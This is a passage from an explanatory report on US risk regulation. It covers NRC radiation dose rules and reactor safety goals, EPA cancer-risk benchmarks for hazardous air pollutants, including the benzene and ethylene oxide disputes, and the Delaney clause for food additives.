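Expert bodies have mostly supported the existing system. The ICRP still recommends reducing doses below the limits where reasonable, which it calls optimisation. In 2018 its American counterpart, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, concluded that there was no scientific reason to change the main numeric criteria, except possibly the one for the lens of the eye. The council had already recommended cutting the lens limit for workers from 15 rem a year to 5. The NRC kept it at 15 rem because it considered the findings preliminary. However, it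 excluded the eye from the new route for exceeding worker limits.

The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that speakers at an NRC meeting in July 2025 disagreed about whether recent science supported the linear model. Some critics think the NRC should have gone further. Devanney's *Trump's NRC Executive Order* argues that the model overstates the harm from a reactor accident by orders of magnitude and that the NRC must replace it. The anti-nuclear group NIRS, by contrast, compared the order to policies of 1986 and 1990 that would have treated some radiation as "below regulatory concern". NIRS says Congress overturned those policies. The comparison partly fits the later proposal, which would let companies skip the cost analysis for public doses below 25 millirem, though they would still have to control their emissions.

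Doses may not rise much at existing plants, because companies could keep their present programmes. The effect is likely to be greater at new reactors, where designers could leave out shielding that fails the cost test. Adding shielding later would be much more expensive.

### Why the duty was easier to remove than the limit

The Department of Energy abolished the open-ended duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), and the NRC proposed to do the same while keeping its main dose limits. One likely reason the NRC treated the two differently is that raising a limit and removing ALARA need different justifications. The NRC would have to justify a higher limit by arguing that people can acceptably receive more radiation, and its own review of the science gave it little basis for that. It could justify removing ALARA by arguing that the duty was vague and that the limits already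 gave adequate protection, which is the standard the law requires.

However, the NRC proposed to relax some criteria even though they were numeric, including raising the air-emissions constraint by a factor of two and a half. A company that exceeds this constraint must report it and take corrective action, but has not broken the public dose limit. The NRC also proposed to raise the accident criteria, which are in guidance. It kept only the figures for the two main legal limits, and it proposed new ways to exceed those limits.

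The public limit could still change. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, suggested raising it, partly to make the public more accepting of radiation. The NRC declined to propose an increase but asked commenters what level would be appropriate if it raised the limit.

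## US cancer-risk numbers for air pollutants and food additives

For many cancer-causing chemicals, as for radiation, no level is completely safe if every dose carries some risk. US law has dealt with this problem very differently for air pollutants and food additives. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 from toxic air pollutants is acceptable, but it can depart from that figure if it gives reasons. In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Congress endorsed EPA's approach to air pollutants in the Clean Air Act in 1990, and in 1996 it removed pesticide residues from the food ban.

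### The vinyl chloride ruling

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that provides "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, causes a rare liver cancer, and scientists knew of no harmless dose. In 1976 EPA required plants to use the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95%. It went no further because it thought closing the industry would cost grossly more than the remaining risk justified. This reasoning is close to the British test of what is reasonably practicable.

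The Environmental Defense Fund sued EPA, which agreed in a settlement to propose a stricter standard with an eventual goal of zero emissions. The agency published the proposal in 1977 and withdrew it in 1985, citing unreasonable costs and unproven technology. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) challenged the withdrawal in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A panel accepted EPA's reliance on cost in November 1986, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*. The full court then reheard the case and reached a different result.

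In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), Judge Bork rejected both sides' readings of the law. NRDC argued that scientific uncertainty obliged EPA to prohibit all emissions. The court replied that "safe" does not mean risk-free. It also thought that if Congress had meant to shut down steelmaking, oil refining and coal power, at least one member would have mentioned it.

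The court rejected EPA's reading because the agency had never asked whether the remaining risk was acceptable. At the hearing, EPA's lawyer said that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the agency could allow 99 if a stricter limit would cost far too much.

The court required two steps. EPA must first decide what level of emissions is safe by looking only at health, and if it finds no acceptable level, it must set the standard at zero. It may then go lower to provide the ample margin, and at that point it can consider cost and feasibility. Cost therefore cannot justify a standard above the safe level. The judges left the choice of a number to EPA, which had to decide "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live".

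### The benzene rule

EPA chose its cancer-risk numbers for air pollutants in a September 1989 rule on benzene, which causes leukaemia. It had proposed four ways to judge acceptable risk: case-by-case judgment, a cap of one cancer case a year, a ceiling on individual risk of 1 in 10,000, or a ceiling of 1 in a million. The final rule, EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), combined elements of all four.

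The individual risk is the cancer risk to a hypothetical person who breathes the highest modelled outdoor concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. In the first step, EPA normally treats a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 as acceptable, but the figure is not "a rigid line". EPA also weighs the expected number of cancers, the number of people exposed and the strength of the evidence, so it can reject a lower risk or accept a higher one. In the second step, it tries to reduce the risk to 1 in a million for as many people as possible, taking cost into account.

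The two numbers guide EPA in setting an emission or equipment standard. Companies must meet that standard, not the numbers themselves.

The rule immediately tested how firm the presumption was. The table gives EPA's estimates of the risk to the most exposed person.

| Source of benzene | Lifetime risk before | Lifetime risk after | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | No federal standard |
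| Storage tanks | 4 in 100,000 to 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | New equipment standards |
| Coke by-product plants | 7 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | New standards, cutting emissions by 97% |
| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 | Existing standards kept |

The cancer-risk estimates for coke plants and equipment leaks stayed above the benchmark, but EPA accepted the risks because it believed the estimates were based on overstated emissions. A rough correction would have brought the risk from leaks close to 1 in 10,000, but EPA had not yet been able to produce a proper estimate. Under a binding limit, EPA would have needed that estimate before it could leave the standards unchanged.

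The decision on storage tanks depended on cost. The next level of control would have cost about $1.3 million a year and prevented one cancer case every 100 years, which works out to about $130 million per case.

### Converting lifetime risk to yearly risk

EPA's figures cover a lifetime, whereas the Dutch and British criteria are yearly. Spread evenly over 70 years, a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 700,000 a year, or about 1.4 in a million. A lifetime risk of 1 in a million is 1 in 70 million a year.

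EPA's benchmark is therefore slightly looser than the Dutch limit for homes near hazardous sites, and its one-in-a-million lifetime aim is 70 times stricter than the Dutch one-in-a-million annual figure. The comparison is approximate because EPA counts all cancer cases, fatal or not, while the Dutch limit covers only deaths.

Lifetime exposure at the NRC's public dose limit for radiation carries a 0.35% risk of fatal cancer, which is 35 times EPA's benchmark.

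### One in a million as a trigger

Under the 1970 Clean Air Act, EPA listed only eight hazardous pollutants in twenty years. In 1990 Congress listed 191 itself and told EPA to begin with technology-based standards. These required existing plants in each industry to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12%. Within eight years of setting those standards, EPA had to address the remaining risk. If the most exposed person still faced a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, EPA "shall promulgate standards" under the amended act. Another paragraph of the act preserved EPA's existing interpretation of the law and cited the benzene rule by its Federal Register date and page.

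In 2006 EPA reviewed 238 facilities that make or use synthetic organic chemicals. It estimated that nobody faced a cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 and that two facilities posed a risk at that level, and it left the standards unchanged. NRDC and a Louisiana group sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act required EPA to reduce everyone's risk to 1 in a million.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008). Judge Silberman pointed out that the act told EPA to issue standards but did not say that they must reduce risk to 1 in a million. The Senate had passed a bill with a fixed limit for carcinogens, but Congress chose the more flexible House version. EPA must therefore hold a rulemaking when the risk is above 1 in a million, but it may readopt the old standards. The figure works much like the British screening level, except that the regulator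 has a legal duty to review the standards when the risk is above it.

The reference to the benzene rule strengthened the looser number, 1 in 10,000. EPA had called it a presumption, but the court described it as the maximum risk anyone should face. An administrator who wanted to replace it with 1 in 1,000 would now have to explain how the change fitted an interpretation Congress had deliberately preserved.

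The 2008 ruling relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The court called EPA's reading reasonable but "not an inevitable one". The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024 but said that earlier decisions based on it remain precedents, so the 2008 ruling still stands.

### The dispute over ethylene oxide

Once the benchmark was settled, companies had more to gain by disputing how EPA calculated the risk. EPA estimates a person's added cancer risk by multiplying their lifetime exposure to a chemical by the chemical's potency, the extra cancer risk per unit of exposure. In 2016, after an eighteen-year review, it published a new potency for ethylene oxide, a gas used to make plastics and antifreeze and to sterilise medical equipment. Its researchers had concluded that the gas was 30 to 60 times as carcinogenic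 as they had thought, according to the *New York Times* investigation *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026).

If a plant's ethylene oxide emissions posed an estimated cancer risk of 4 in a million, a 50-fold increase in the chemical's estimated potency would raise that risk to 2 in 10,000, twice the benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

In 2020 EPA tightened the standards for one group of chemical plants after estimating a maximum cancer risk of 4 in 10,000, mainly from ethylene oxide. Huntsman Petrochemical and two trade associations challenged EPA's estimate of the chemical's potency. They preferred a model from Texas's environmental agency that put its cancer risk about 3,000 times lower. If ethylene oxide accounted for the whole risk from the plants, the Texas model would have put that risk at about 1 in 7.5 million, far below even EPA's aim, instead of four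 times the acceptable level.

EPA and Texas disagreed mostly about how to fit a curve to data on workers who had sterilised equipment with ethylene oxide. EPA used two straight lines, a steep one at low exposures and a flatter one at high exposures. Texas used a single shallow line. EPA gave most weight to the fit at low exposures because people who live near a plant breathe low concentrations.

Texas then tested EPA's model against the same group of workers and found that it predicted many more deaths from lymphoid cancers than had occurred. EPA replied that employed people are healthier than the general population and that Texas had not allowed enough for this. Texas had assumed a difference of 15 to 16%, while EPA thought the data indicated 22 to 28%.

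The companies also pointed out that the study had few direct measurements of exposure before 1978. EPA relied on a reconstruction of the earlier levels, and its outside scientific advisers supported its use of the data. Their support made the choice defensible, but the earlier exposure levels remained uncertain.

In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Garcia, 2024). Judge Garcia wrote that the court gives EPA's scientific judgements an "extreme degree of deference". The court said the Texas model "may have advantages", but found that EPA had answered the objections and rationally explained its own choice. According to King (2024), in *DC Circuit rebuffs bid to block EPA chemical emissions crackdown*, the challengers had argued that the end of *Chevron* helped their case. The end of *Chevron* made no difference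 because that doctrine concerned the meaning of laws, and this dispute was about statistics.

The ruling protects EPA's choice of potency figure more than it protects the public, because a court that defers to EPA when it adopts a high potency would probably also defer if EPA switched to a low one and explained why. EPA has since proposed to rescind risk-based standards for ethylene oxide. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected that the agency had changed its position on the potency without properly explaining the change, even though the D.C. Circuit had upheld the earlier figure. If EPA adopts a lower potency, plants could emit more of the gas under the same 1-in-10,000 benchmark.

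### The presidential exemptions

EPA issued stricter rules for sterilisers in April 2024. In May it did the same for synthetic organic chemical plants, whose standards it had not tightened in 2006. EPA estimated that the chemical plant rule would cut cancer risk in nearby communities by 96%, according to *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*, NRDC's summary of one of the lawsuits described below.

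President Trump began exempting facilities from the new rules in April 2025. The Clean Air Act allows a president to do this for two years at a time if the technology needed to comply is not available and the exemption is in the interest of national security. No earlier president had used the power. Trump used it seven times in 2025, according to NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*.

The exemptions covered 71 coal-fired power plants, 70 chemical plants, about 40 sterilisers, one of the country's two operating copper smelters, and every plant in the coke and taconite (iron-ore) industries. Lipton and Joselow found that by October 2026 the total was 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, and that about 3.3 million people lived within three miles of at least one of them. Some of the rules, such as the one for coal plants, mainly concern mercury and other toxic metals, so the exemptions do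 not all raise cancer risk in the same way.

The exemptions weakened the new emission standards by narrowing their scope. The benchmark, the potency estimate and the standards themselves stayed the same, but the standards did not apply to the exempted plants for two years. EPA's two-step method could not prevent this, because the president can grant an exemption without calculating anyone's risk.

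The proclamations state in nearly identical words that the technology does not exist in a commercially viable form. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), by an NRDC lawyer who works on the lawsuits, disputes this. Some of the coal plants and sterilisers had already reported emissions that met the new standards, and some of the requirements were for routine work such as checking for leaks. In October 2025 EPA concluded that coke plants would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges", but six weeks later the president determined that the technology was unavailable.

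The lawyer represents one side, but Lipton and Joselow reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents and also concluded that the equipment was readily available and that the national security claims had little supporting detail.

Environmental groups have brought five lawsuits in the federal district court in Washington. The government's main defence is that no court may review the president's determinations. If the judges agree, the act's two conditions will have little practical effect, because a president could satisfy them just by declaring them met.

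Twelve groups filed the first suit, over the coal plants, in June 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*). The judge put the case on hold because of EPA's plan to repeal the underlying rule, and in November 2025 refused to reconsider (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Upholds Abeyance Of Power Plant Exemption Suit*, 2025). A suit over the sterilisers followed in January 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump*). By mid-2026, both sides in the chemical plant case had asked for judgment without a trial (U.S. Department of Justice, *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

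The lawsuits were still pending in August 2026, and delay favours the exempted companies. In September, *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* (Gardiner, 2026) reported that EPA was working to rewrite the chemical rule. If EPA finishes the rewrite before the exemptions expire, some plants may never have to meet the 2024 standards, whatever the courts decide about the president's power.

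### The Delaney clause

The rule for food additives left much less room for judgement. The Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. It was part of a 1958 law that required companies to show that a new additive was safe before selling it. In 1960, Congress added a similar clause for colourings, which also covers dyes in drugs and cosmetics.

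An absolute ban has an advantage over a numeric criterion because nobody has to estimate the size of the risk. The three-thousandfold gap between the Texas and EPA models would not matter under the Delaney clause. Once the FDA found that ethylene oxide caused cancer, it would have to refuse approval under either model.

The ban did not cover natural contaminants, such as the moulds that grow on peanuts, or ingredients that experts already generally recognised as safe. It became less practical as chemists learned to detect much smaller traces and laboratories tested more chemicals on animals at high doses, because the same wording then prohibited more substances at ever lower levels of risk.

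In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after it caused bladder tumours in rats. The public objected strongly, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. It renewed the suspension repeatedly and dropped the label in 2000, after scientists concluded that the rat tumours probably did not indicate a danger to people.

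The FDA also narrowed the ban itself when it reviewed a green dye that did not cause cancer in tests but contained traces of an impurity that did. The FDA decided that the clause applied only to the dye as a whole and that it could approve the dye if the risk from the impurity was small enough. A federal appeals court upheld this in *Scott v. FDA* (1984), and risk estimates have since had a role under a law that was meant to work without them.

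### No exception for trivial risks

In 1986, the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics and external drugs, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in animals. It estimated the lifetime risk to users as at most 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. It argued that the law contained an unwritten exception for risks that small.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), three months after the vinyl chloride ruling. The judges accepted that the risks were trivial, but held that Congress had chosen a rigid rule and expected the agency to ask for a change in the law if the results were bad.

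EPA accepted an estimated cancer risk of 2 in 10,000 from coke plants, 1,800 times the risk that the court said the FDA could not accept from Red No. 19. The same court was applying different instructions from Congress. The Clean Air Act required EPA to judge what was safe, while the Delaney clause required the FDA to determine only whether a substance caused cancer.

For pesticides, EPA set the permitted residues on raw crops by weighing risks against benefits. But if processing concentrated a residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, the law treated it as a food additive subject to the Delaney clause, so a fungicide allowed on grapes could be illegal in raisins.

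A committee of the National Academy of Sciences criticised this arrangement in 1987 because the clause could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. It recommended a single standard of negligible risk for raw and processed food.

EPA tried to adopt that approach for processed food without waiting for Congress. It refused to withdraw its approvals for residues of four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) because it considered their cancer risks negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against EPA, finding that the clause was clear and that only Congress could change it. In a later settlement, EPA agreed to a timetable for deciding which other pesticide uses the clause prohibited.

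### What replaced the ban, and what remains of it

Farmers and food companies urgently wanted reform because they could lose many pesticides at once. Environmental groups wanted better protection for children. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 gave each side some of what it wanted, and Congress passed it without a dissenting vote.

The act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm from all exposure to a pesticide, including through drinking water and use in the home. It contains no general numeric limit. In its report, a House committee said it expected EPA to treat a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million as meeting the standard. For some pesticides already in use, the act allows up to twice the normal lifetime risk if losing the pesticide would create a greater danger to consumers or seriously disrupt the food supply.

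The act also requires EPA to apply an extra tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe. Courts enforce this presumption by examining the agency's reasons. In *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2011), the court partly overturned an EPA order because the agency had not given an explanation that the act required. The court rejected NRDC's argument that EPA could not reduce the margin until it had finished a separate programme to test pesticides for effects on hormones.

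The 1996 act relaxed the law for processed food by allowing small cancer risks that the Delaney clause had prohibited, but it tightened the law for raw produce, where EPA could previously accept larger risks in return for economic benefits.

The Delaney clause still applies to food additives and colourings. In 2018 the FDA withdrew approval for six synthetic flavourings under the clause, although the agency thought they posed no real danger in food. In January 2025 it revoked approval of Red No. 3 in food and drugs taken by mouth because the dye had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. The FDA said the mechanism that caused these tumours does not occur in people. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using the dye.

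The FDA had banned the same dye in cosmetics in 1990, citing the same clause. It allowed the dye in food for another 35 years, until it acted on a petition from consumer and health groups, so even an absolute ban depended on the agency's willingness to apply it.

The Delaney Clause has lasted where it was easy to comply with. A candy maker can switch to another red dye, but in 1977 saccharin had no artificial substitute, and in the 1990s farmers could not quickly replace dozens of pesticides. In both cases, the law gave regulators and courts no way to make an exception, so the affected industries went to Congress. EPA could accept the risk from coke plants on its own authority, which is probably one reason nobody has had to change its benchmark since 1989.

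## The NRC safety goals and the decision not to write them into law

Congress gave EPA's benzene benchmark legal weight by citing it in a statute, but it has never done the same for the NRC's numeric safety goals for American nuclear reactors. The NRC published the goals in a non-binding policy statement in 1986, and its staff have since used them to judge which further safety measures are worth requiring. In 2023 the staff proposed putting the numbers into a regulation for new types of reactor. The agency's commissioners rejected the proposal in March 2024. The final rule, issued two years later, requires each applicant to propose its own measure of overall risk.

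### Two goals and two numbers

The NRC developed its safety goals in response to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission investigated the accident, and its recommendations prompted the NRC to start work on a policy, according to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001). The NRC issued a first policy statement in 1983, evaluated it, and adopted the final one in August 1986, according to an NRC history of the goals.

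The statement sets two qualitative goals. The first is that people near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The second is that the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) turn these goals into numbers by comparing a plant's risk with risks Americans already face.

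| | Early deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reactor accidents | Operation of the plant |
| Person considered | Average resident within 1 mile | Average resident within 10 miles |
| Yearly risk from all other causes | 5 in 10,000 (accidents) | 2 in 1,000 (cancer) |
| Objective: 0.1% of that risk | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |

The 0.1% share was a policy judgement about how small an added risk must be to be insignificant. Because the objectives are percentages, they could in principle change with the death rates. Accidental deaths reached nearly 7 in 10,000 in 2022, largely because of drug overdoses, and 0.1% of that is about 7 in 10 million, but the NRC still uses 5 in 10 million.

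The objective for early deaths is half the Dutch limit of 1 in a million for homes near hazardous sites, but it is not necessarily stricter, because the QHO covers an average resident while the Dutch limit protects the person at the most exposed house. Suppose half the people within a mile of a plant face a risk of 9 in 10 million and the other half, who live upwind, face 1 in 10 million. The average is 5 in 10 million, so the plant meets the objective even though half its neighbours face a risk above that level.

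The cancer objective is supposed to reflect the goal for society, but it does not limit societal risk in the way that an F-N curve does. A plant with 100,000 people within ten miles could cause an average of 0.2 cancer deaths a year and just meet the objective, while a plant with a million people within ten miles could cause two. The objective is still strict for each individual, since by the NRC's figures a year of exposure at its public dose limit carries 25 times as much cancer risk as the objective allows.

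NRC staff (1998) pointed out two other gaps. The QHOs leave out environmental damage, which Chernobyl had shown could be a major consequence of an accident. They are also yearly averages, so they can hide short periods of much higher risk, for example when operators have partly drained a reactor's cooling system during a shutdown. Travers, then the NRC's most senior staff official, recommended a modified statement in 2001, but the agency still uses the 1986 version.

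### Core damage as a substitute for deaths

To check a plant against a QHO, an analyst has to follow an accident from the first equipment failure through the melting of the fuel and the escape of radioactive material to the deaths of people downwind. NRC staff usually stop earlier and use one of two surrogates. Core damage frequency is the yearly chance of an accident that severely damages the reactor's fuel, and its guideline is 1 in 10,000. Large early release frequency is the yearly chance that a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave, and its guideline is 1 in 100,000.

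A 2007 NRC feasibility study related these figures to the QHOs. It used a 3% chance that a large early release would kill an average person within a mile, and a 0.4% chance that a core-damage accident with a failed containment would give an average person within ten miles a fatal cancer.

- Early deaths: 0.00001 × 0.03 = 3 in 10 million, against an objective of 5 in 10 million.
- Cancer deaths: 0.0001 × 0.004 = 4 in 10 million, against an objective of 2 in a million.

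A plant that meets both surrogates should therefore meet both QHOs, with a larger margin for cancer. The surrogates are still not very demanding for the country as a whole. If each of about 95 American reactors had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the country would average one core damage accident about every 105 years.

The substitution works only for light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. All current American nuclear power plants use this type of reactor. In some newer designs the fuel is molten during normal operation, so "core damage" has no clear meaning.

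### Screening new requirements and licence changes

The staff use the surrogates mainly to decide whether a proposed requirement for existing plants deserves further study. They estimate how much it would reduce core damage frequency and how likely the containment building is to fail in the accidents it would prevent. Suppose a backup pump would cut core damage frequency by 2 in 100,000 a year, and the containment would fail in more than a tenth of the accidents that the pump prevents. The proposal would normally go on to a cost-benefit analysis. A pump that reduced the frequency by less than 1 in a million a year would normally go no further, even if it were cheap.

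Since the late 1990s the staff have also used these numbers to assess licence changes that companies request. If a company asks to test its emergency generators less often and this would raise core damage frequency by 5 in a million, the staff will consider the request as long as the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. They normally reject increases of more than 1 in 100,000 and treat increases below 1 in a million as very small. The thresholds for large early releases are ten times lower. The staff also look at safety margins and backup systems, so passing the numeric test does not guarantee approval.

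This practice fits awkwardly with the commissioners' 1990 instruction to staff to use the goals generically and "not to make specific licensing decisions", as quoted in the NRC's *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics*, a staff paper on the later rule for new reactors. Although the comparison with the surrogates is only one factor in a licensing decision, that decision is about a particular plant.

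After the 2011 Fukushima accident, NRC staff compared risks with the QHOs when considering whether to make plants move spent fuel from cooling pools to dry storage sooner and whether to require filters on the containment vents of some reactors. The NRC adopted neither requirement. The QHOs were a poor guide to the harm at Fukushima, where radiation caused no early deaths but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The NRC's cost-benefit analysis counts property damage and relocation, but a proposal that fails the screening test may never reach that analysis.

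### Adequate protection in court

The Atomic Energy Act requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The NRC has never expressed this standard as a number. It presumes that a plant meets the standard if it complies with its regulations, but it can also require more. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) went to court twice over the boundary between adequate protection and anything beyond it.

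The first case concerned the backfit rule of 1985, which restricted the NRC to ordering improvements at existing plants only when they would increase safety substantially and be worth their cost. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down because it left room for the NRC to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The court held that the NRC must set that level without regard to cost and may weigh cost only when it requires more than adequate protection. The same court had imposed a very similar two-step procedure on EPA in the vinyl chloride case that summer.

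The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with an exception for improvements needed for adequate protection. UCS sued again, arguing that the exception was of little use unless the NRC defined adequate protection, because the agency could otherwise classify an expensive measure as optional and reject it on cost. The court upheld the new rule in 1989. It found that the act did not require a definition and that the NRC could use its technical judgement to decide case by case what adequate protection meant.

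UCS had identified a real weakness, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether cost has influenced a standard with no stated content. But the ruling also meant that the NRC did not need to defend a precise figure for total risk, which analysts might calculate very differently.

After the 1989 ruling, the safety goals had a clear role in decisions about safety above the legal minimum. In 1990 the commissioners told the staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". NRC staff later noted that the policy statement did not include this guidance. The NRC must require adequate protection regardless of cost. Beyond that, it can require improvements that are worth their cost, and the goals help it decide when to stop looking for them. The British system has a number at both ends of the corresponding range, while the NRC has one only at the lower-risk end.

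A third case tested whether the NRC could use a policy statement to avoid a question in a licensing hearing. Limerick Ecology Action, a local group, wanted the NRC to consider design changes that would reduce the consequences of a severe accident at the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. The NRC refused, relying on its 1985 policy statement that severe accidents at existing plants posed no undue risk.

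In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states held that relying on a policy statement did not satisfy the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to examine alternatives. The statement was not a regulation, and the NRC had not used it to assess the design changes that Limerick Ecology Action proposed. The risk also depended on the site, including how many people lived nearby. The group won the right to have the alternatives studied, but the law did not oblige the NRC to adopt any of them, and the plant is still operating.

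### Whether opponents can enforce the goals

Opponents of a plant cannot enforce the safety goals directly. Suppose a neighbour's expert calculates that people within a mile of a reactor face an average risk of early death of 2 in a million a year, four times the objective. The Dutch limit would not allow a new house where the official figure was that high. In an NRC hearing, the expert's figure would not prove a breach of any regulation, because the goals are only policy and the commissioners have said that individual licences are not decided on them.

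The neighbour could use the calculation to support a different claim, for example that the environmental review overlooked a worthwhile safety measure. The neighbour could also petition the NRC to take action against the plant, but federal courts generally do not review a refusal.

The safety goals can help a company resist a new requirement, although they do not give a plant's neighbour grounds to demand one. The backfit rule is a binding regulation, and a company can invoke it against an improvement that would not increase safety substantially. A plant with a low core damage frequency has less room for a substantial increase in safety.

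### Why the staff wanted the numbers in a regulation

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing rule that would suit any type of reactor. The existing rules, Parts 50 and 52 of the NRC's regulations, contain many detailed requirements for light-water reactors, such as those for emergency cooling. The new rule, Part 53, would mostly specify the results a design had to achieve and let the applicant choose how to achieve them.

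The NRC staff's 2023 draft had two versions. Framework B kept the traditional approach, while Framework A relied much more on risk analysis and included the QHOs among its safety criteria. The staff argued that Framework A needed the QHOs because it left out most of the detailed requirements that together provide adequate protection under the older rules. Without a fixed standard for total risk, they argued, nothing in Framework A would replace those requirements.

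The staff considered three alternatives and rejected each of them:

- Using only surrogates such as core damage frequency would tie the rule to particular types of reactor.
- Developing new safety goals would delay the rule considerably. It would also be difficult, because the QHOs rest partly on the risks that society already accepts and not on a level that the NRC chose for itself.
- Moving the QHOs to guidance would leave a gap that other requirements would have to fill, and earlier attempts to write such requirements had mostly used the QHOs as their starting point.

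The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety and many people in the industry raised concerns about putting the QHOs in the rule. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* that nobody could comply with them because the health effects were too small to measure in real time. The effects are indeed too small to measure. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant that just meets the objective for early deaths, the expected number of deaths is one every 2,000 years. But companies would show compliance by calculation, as they do for the limit on rocket launches. The objection applies only if the rule also requires them to confirm the result by continuous measurement.

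### The commissioners remove the numbers

Annie Caputo, one of the commissioners, deleted the paragraph containing the quantitative health objectives (QHOs) from the draft. In *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, she objected that it would turn goals into "risk-based limits", contrary to the 1990 policy. She added that the NRC has to consider costs in all its regulatory actions except those necessary for adequate protection, and that a fixed risk limit would prevent it from doing so.

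The first objection is correct about the policy, although the staff had compared individual licence changes with the goals for more than twenty years. The second objection puts the NRC in a difficult position because of the 1987 ruling. If the QHOs are necessary for adequate protection, the NRC can impose them regardless of cost, but doing so comes close to defining adequate protection by a number. If they go beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to justify their cost. The staff tried to avoid this problem by treating the QHOs as one of several criteria that together provide adequate protection.

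On 4 March 2024 the commissioners rejected both Framework B and the inclusion of the QHOs in the regulation. In place of the QHOs, they told the staff to require each applicant to propose a "comprehensive plant risk metric", or a set of them, and to explain how it had calculated the result. The metric should cover the plant's total risk as far as practicable, including all operating conditions and hazards. The NRC's secretary, Safford (2024), recorded the decision in *Staff Requirements*.

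The commissioners specified that approval of a metric would not by itself show that a plant provided adequate protection. They told the staff to look for ways to prevent a company from changing an approved metric without permission, such as including it in the licence. But a company would not have to demonstrate continuously that it met the metric, which answered the Breakthrough Institute's objection about measurement. The commissioners also removed the draft's ALARA requirements for plant design.

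Senators from both parties welcomed the changes to the draft, as Utility Dive reported.

### A binding requirement without a number

The NRC published the proposed rule in October 2024 and the final rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), on 30 March 2026, which took effect on 29 April. The rule is optional, and companies can still apply under Parts 50 and 52, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

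Under eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, an applicant's risk analysis must include comprehensive risk metrics that meet "associated risk performance objectives". These objectives must be acceptable to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety", but the regulation doesn't specify the metrics or the objectives. A metric is the quantity the applicant calculates, such as the yearly chance of an early death for an average resident within a mile of the plant. The objective is the value it has to meet, such as 5 in 10 million.

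Measures of total risk had informed the NRC's decisions for decades without being a formal requirement, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). Under Part 53, an application without such a measure is incomplete. An opponent could also argue in a hearing that an applicant's objective does not provide an appropriate level of safety. The 1986 goals never gave opponents a legal basis for that argument, but it would be hard to win because the NRC decides what is appropriate and courts usually defer to its technical judgement.

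The NRC did put a number into a neighbouring section of the rule, which requires applicants to show that a person at the edge of the site would receive no more than 25 rem in a specified set of serious accidents. On the linear model, a dose of 25 rem carries about a 1 in 80 risk of fatal cancer. One commenter wanted a maximum of 10 rem and another wanted 5. In its published response to comments, the NRC (2026) replied that 25 rem is a tool for designing safety features and does not represent an acceptable dose. The figure limits the consequences of particular accidents, so the NRC could include it without saying how much total risk from a plant is acceptable.

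### The dispute over the risk metric

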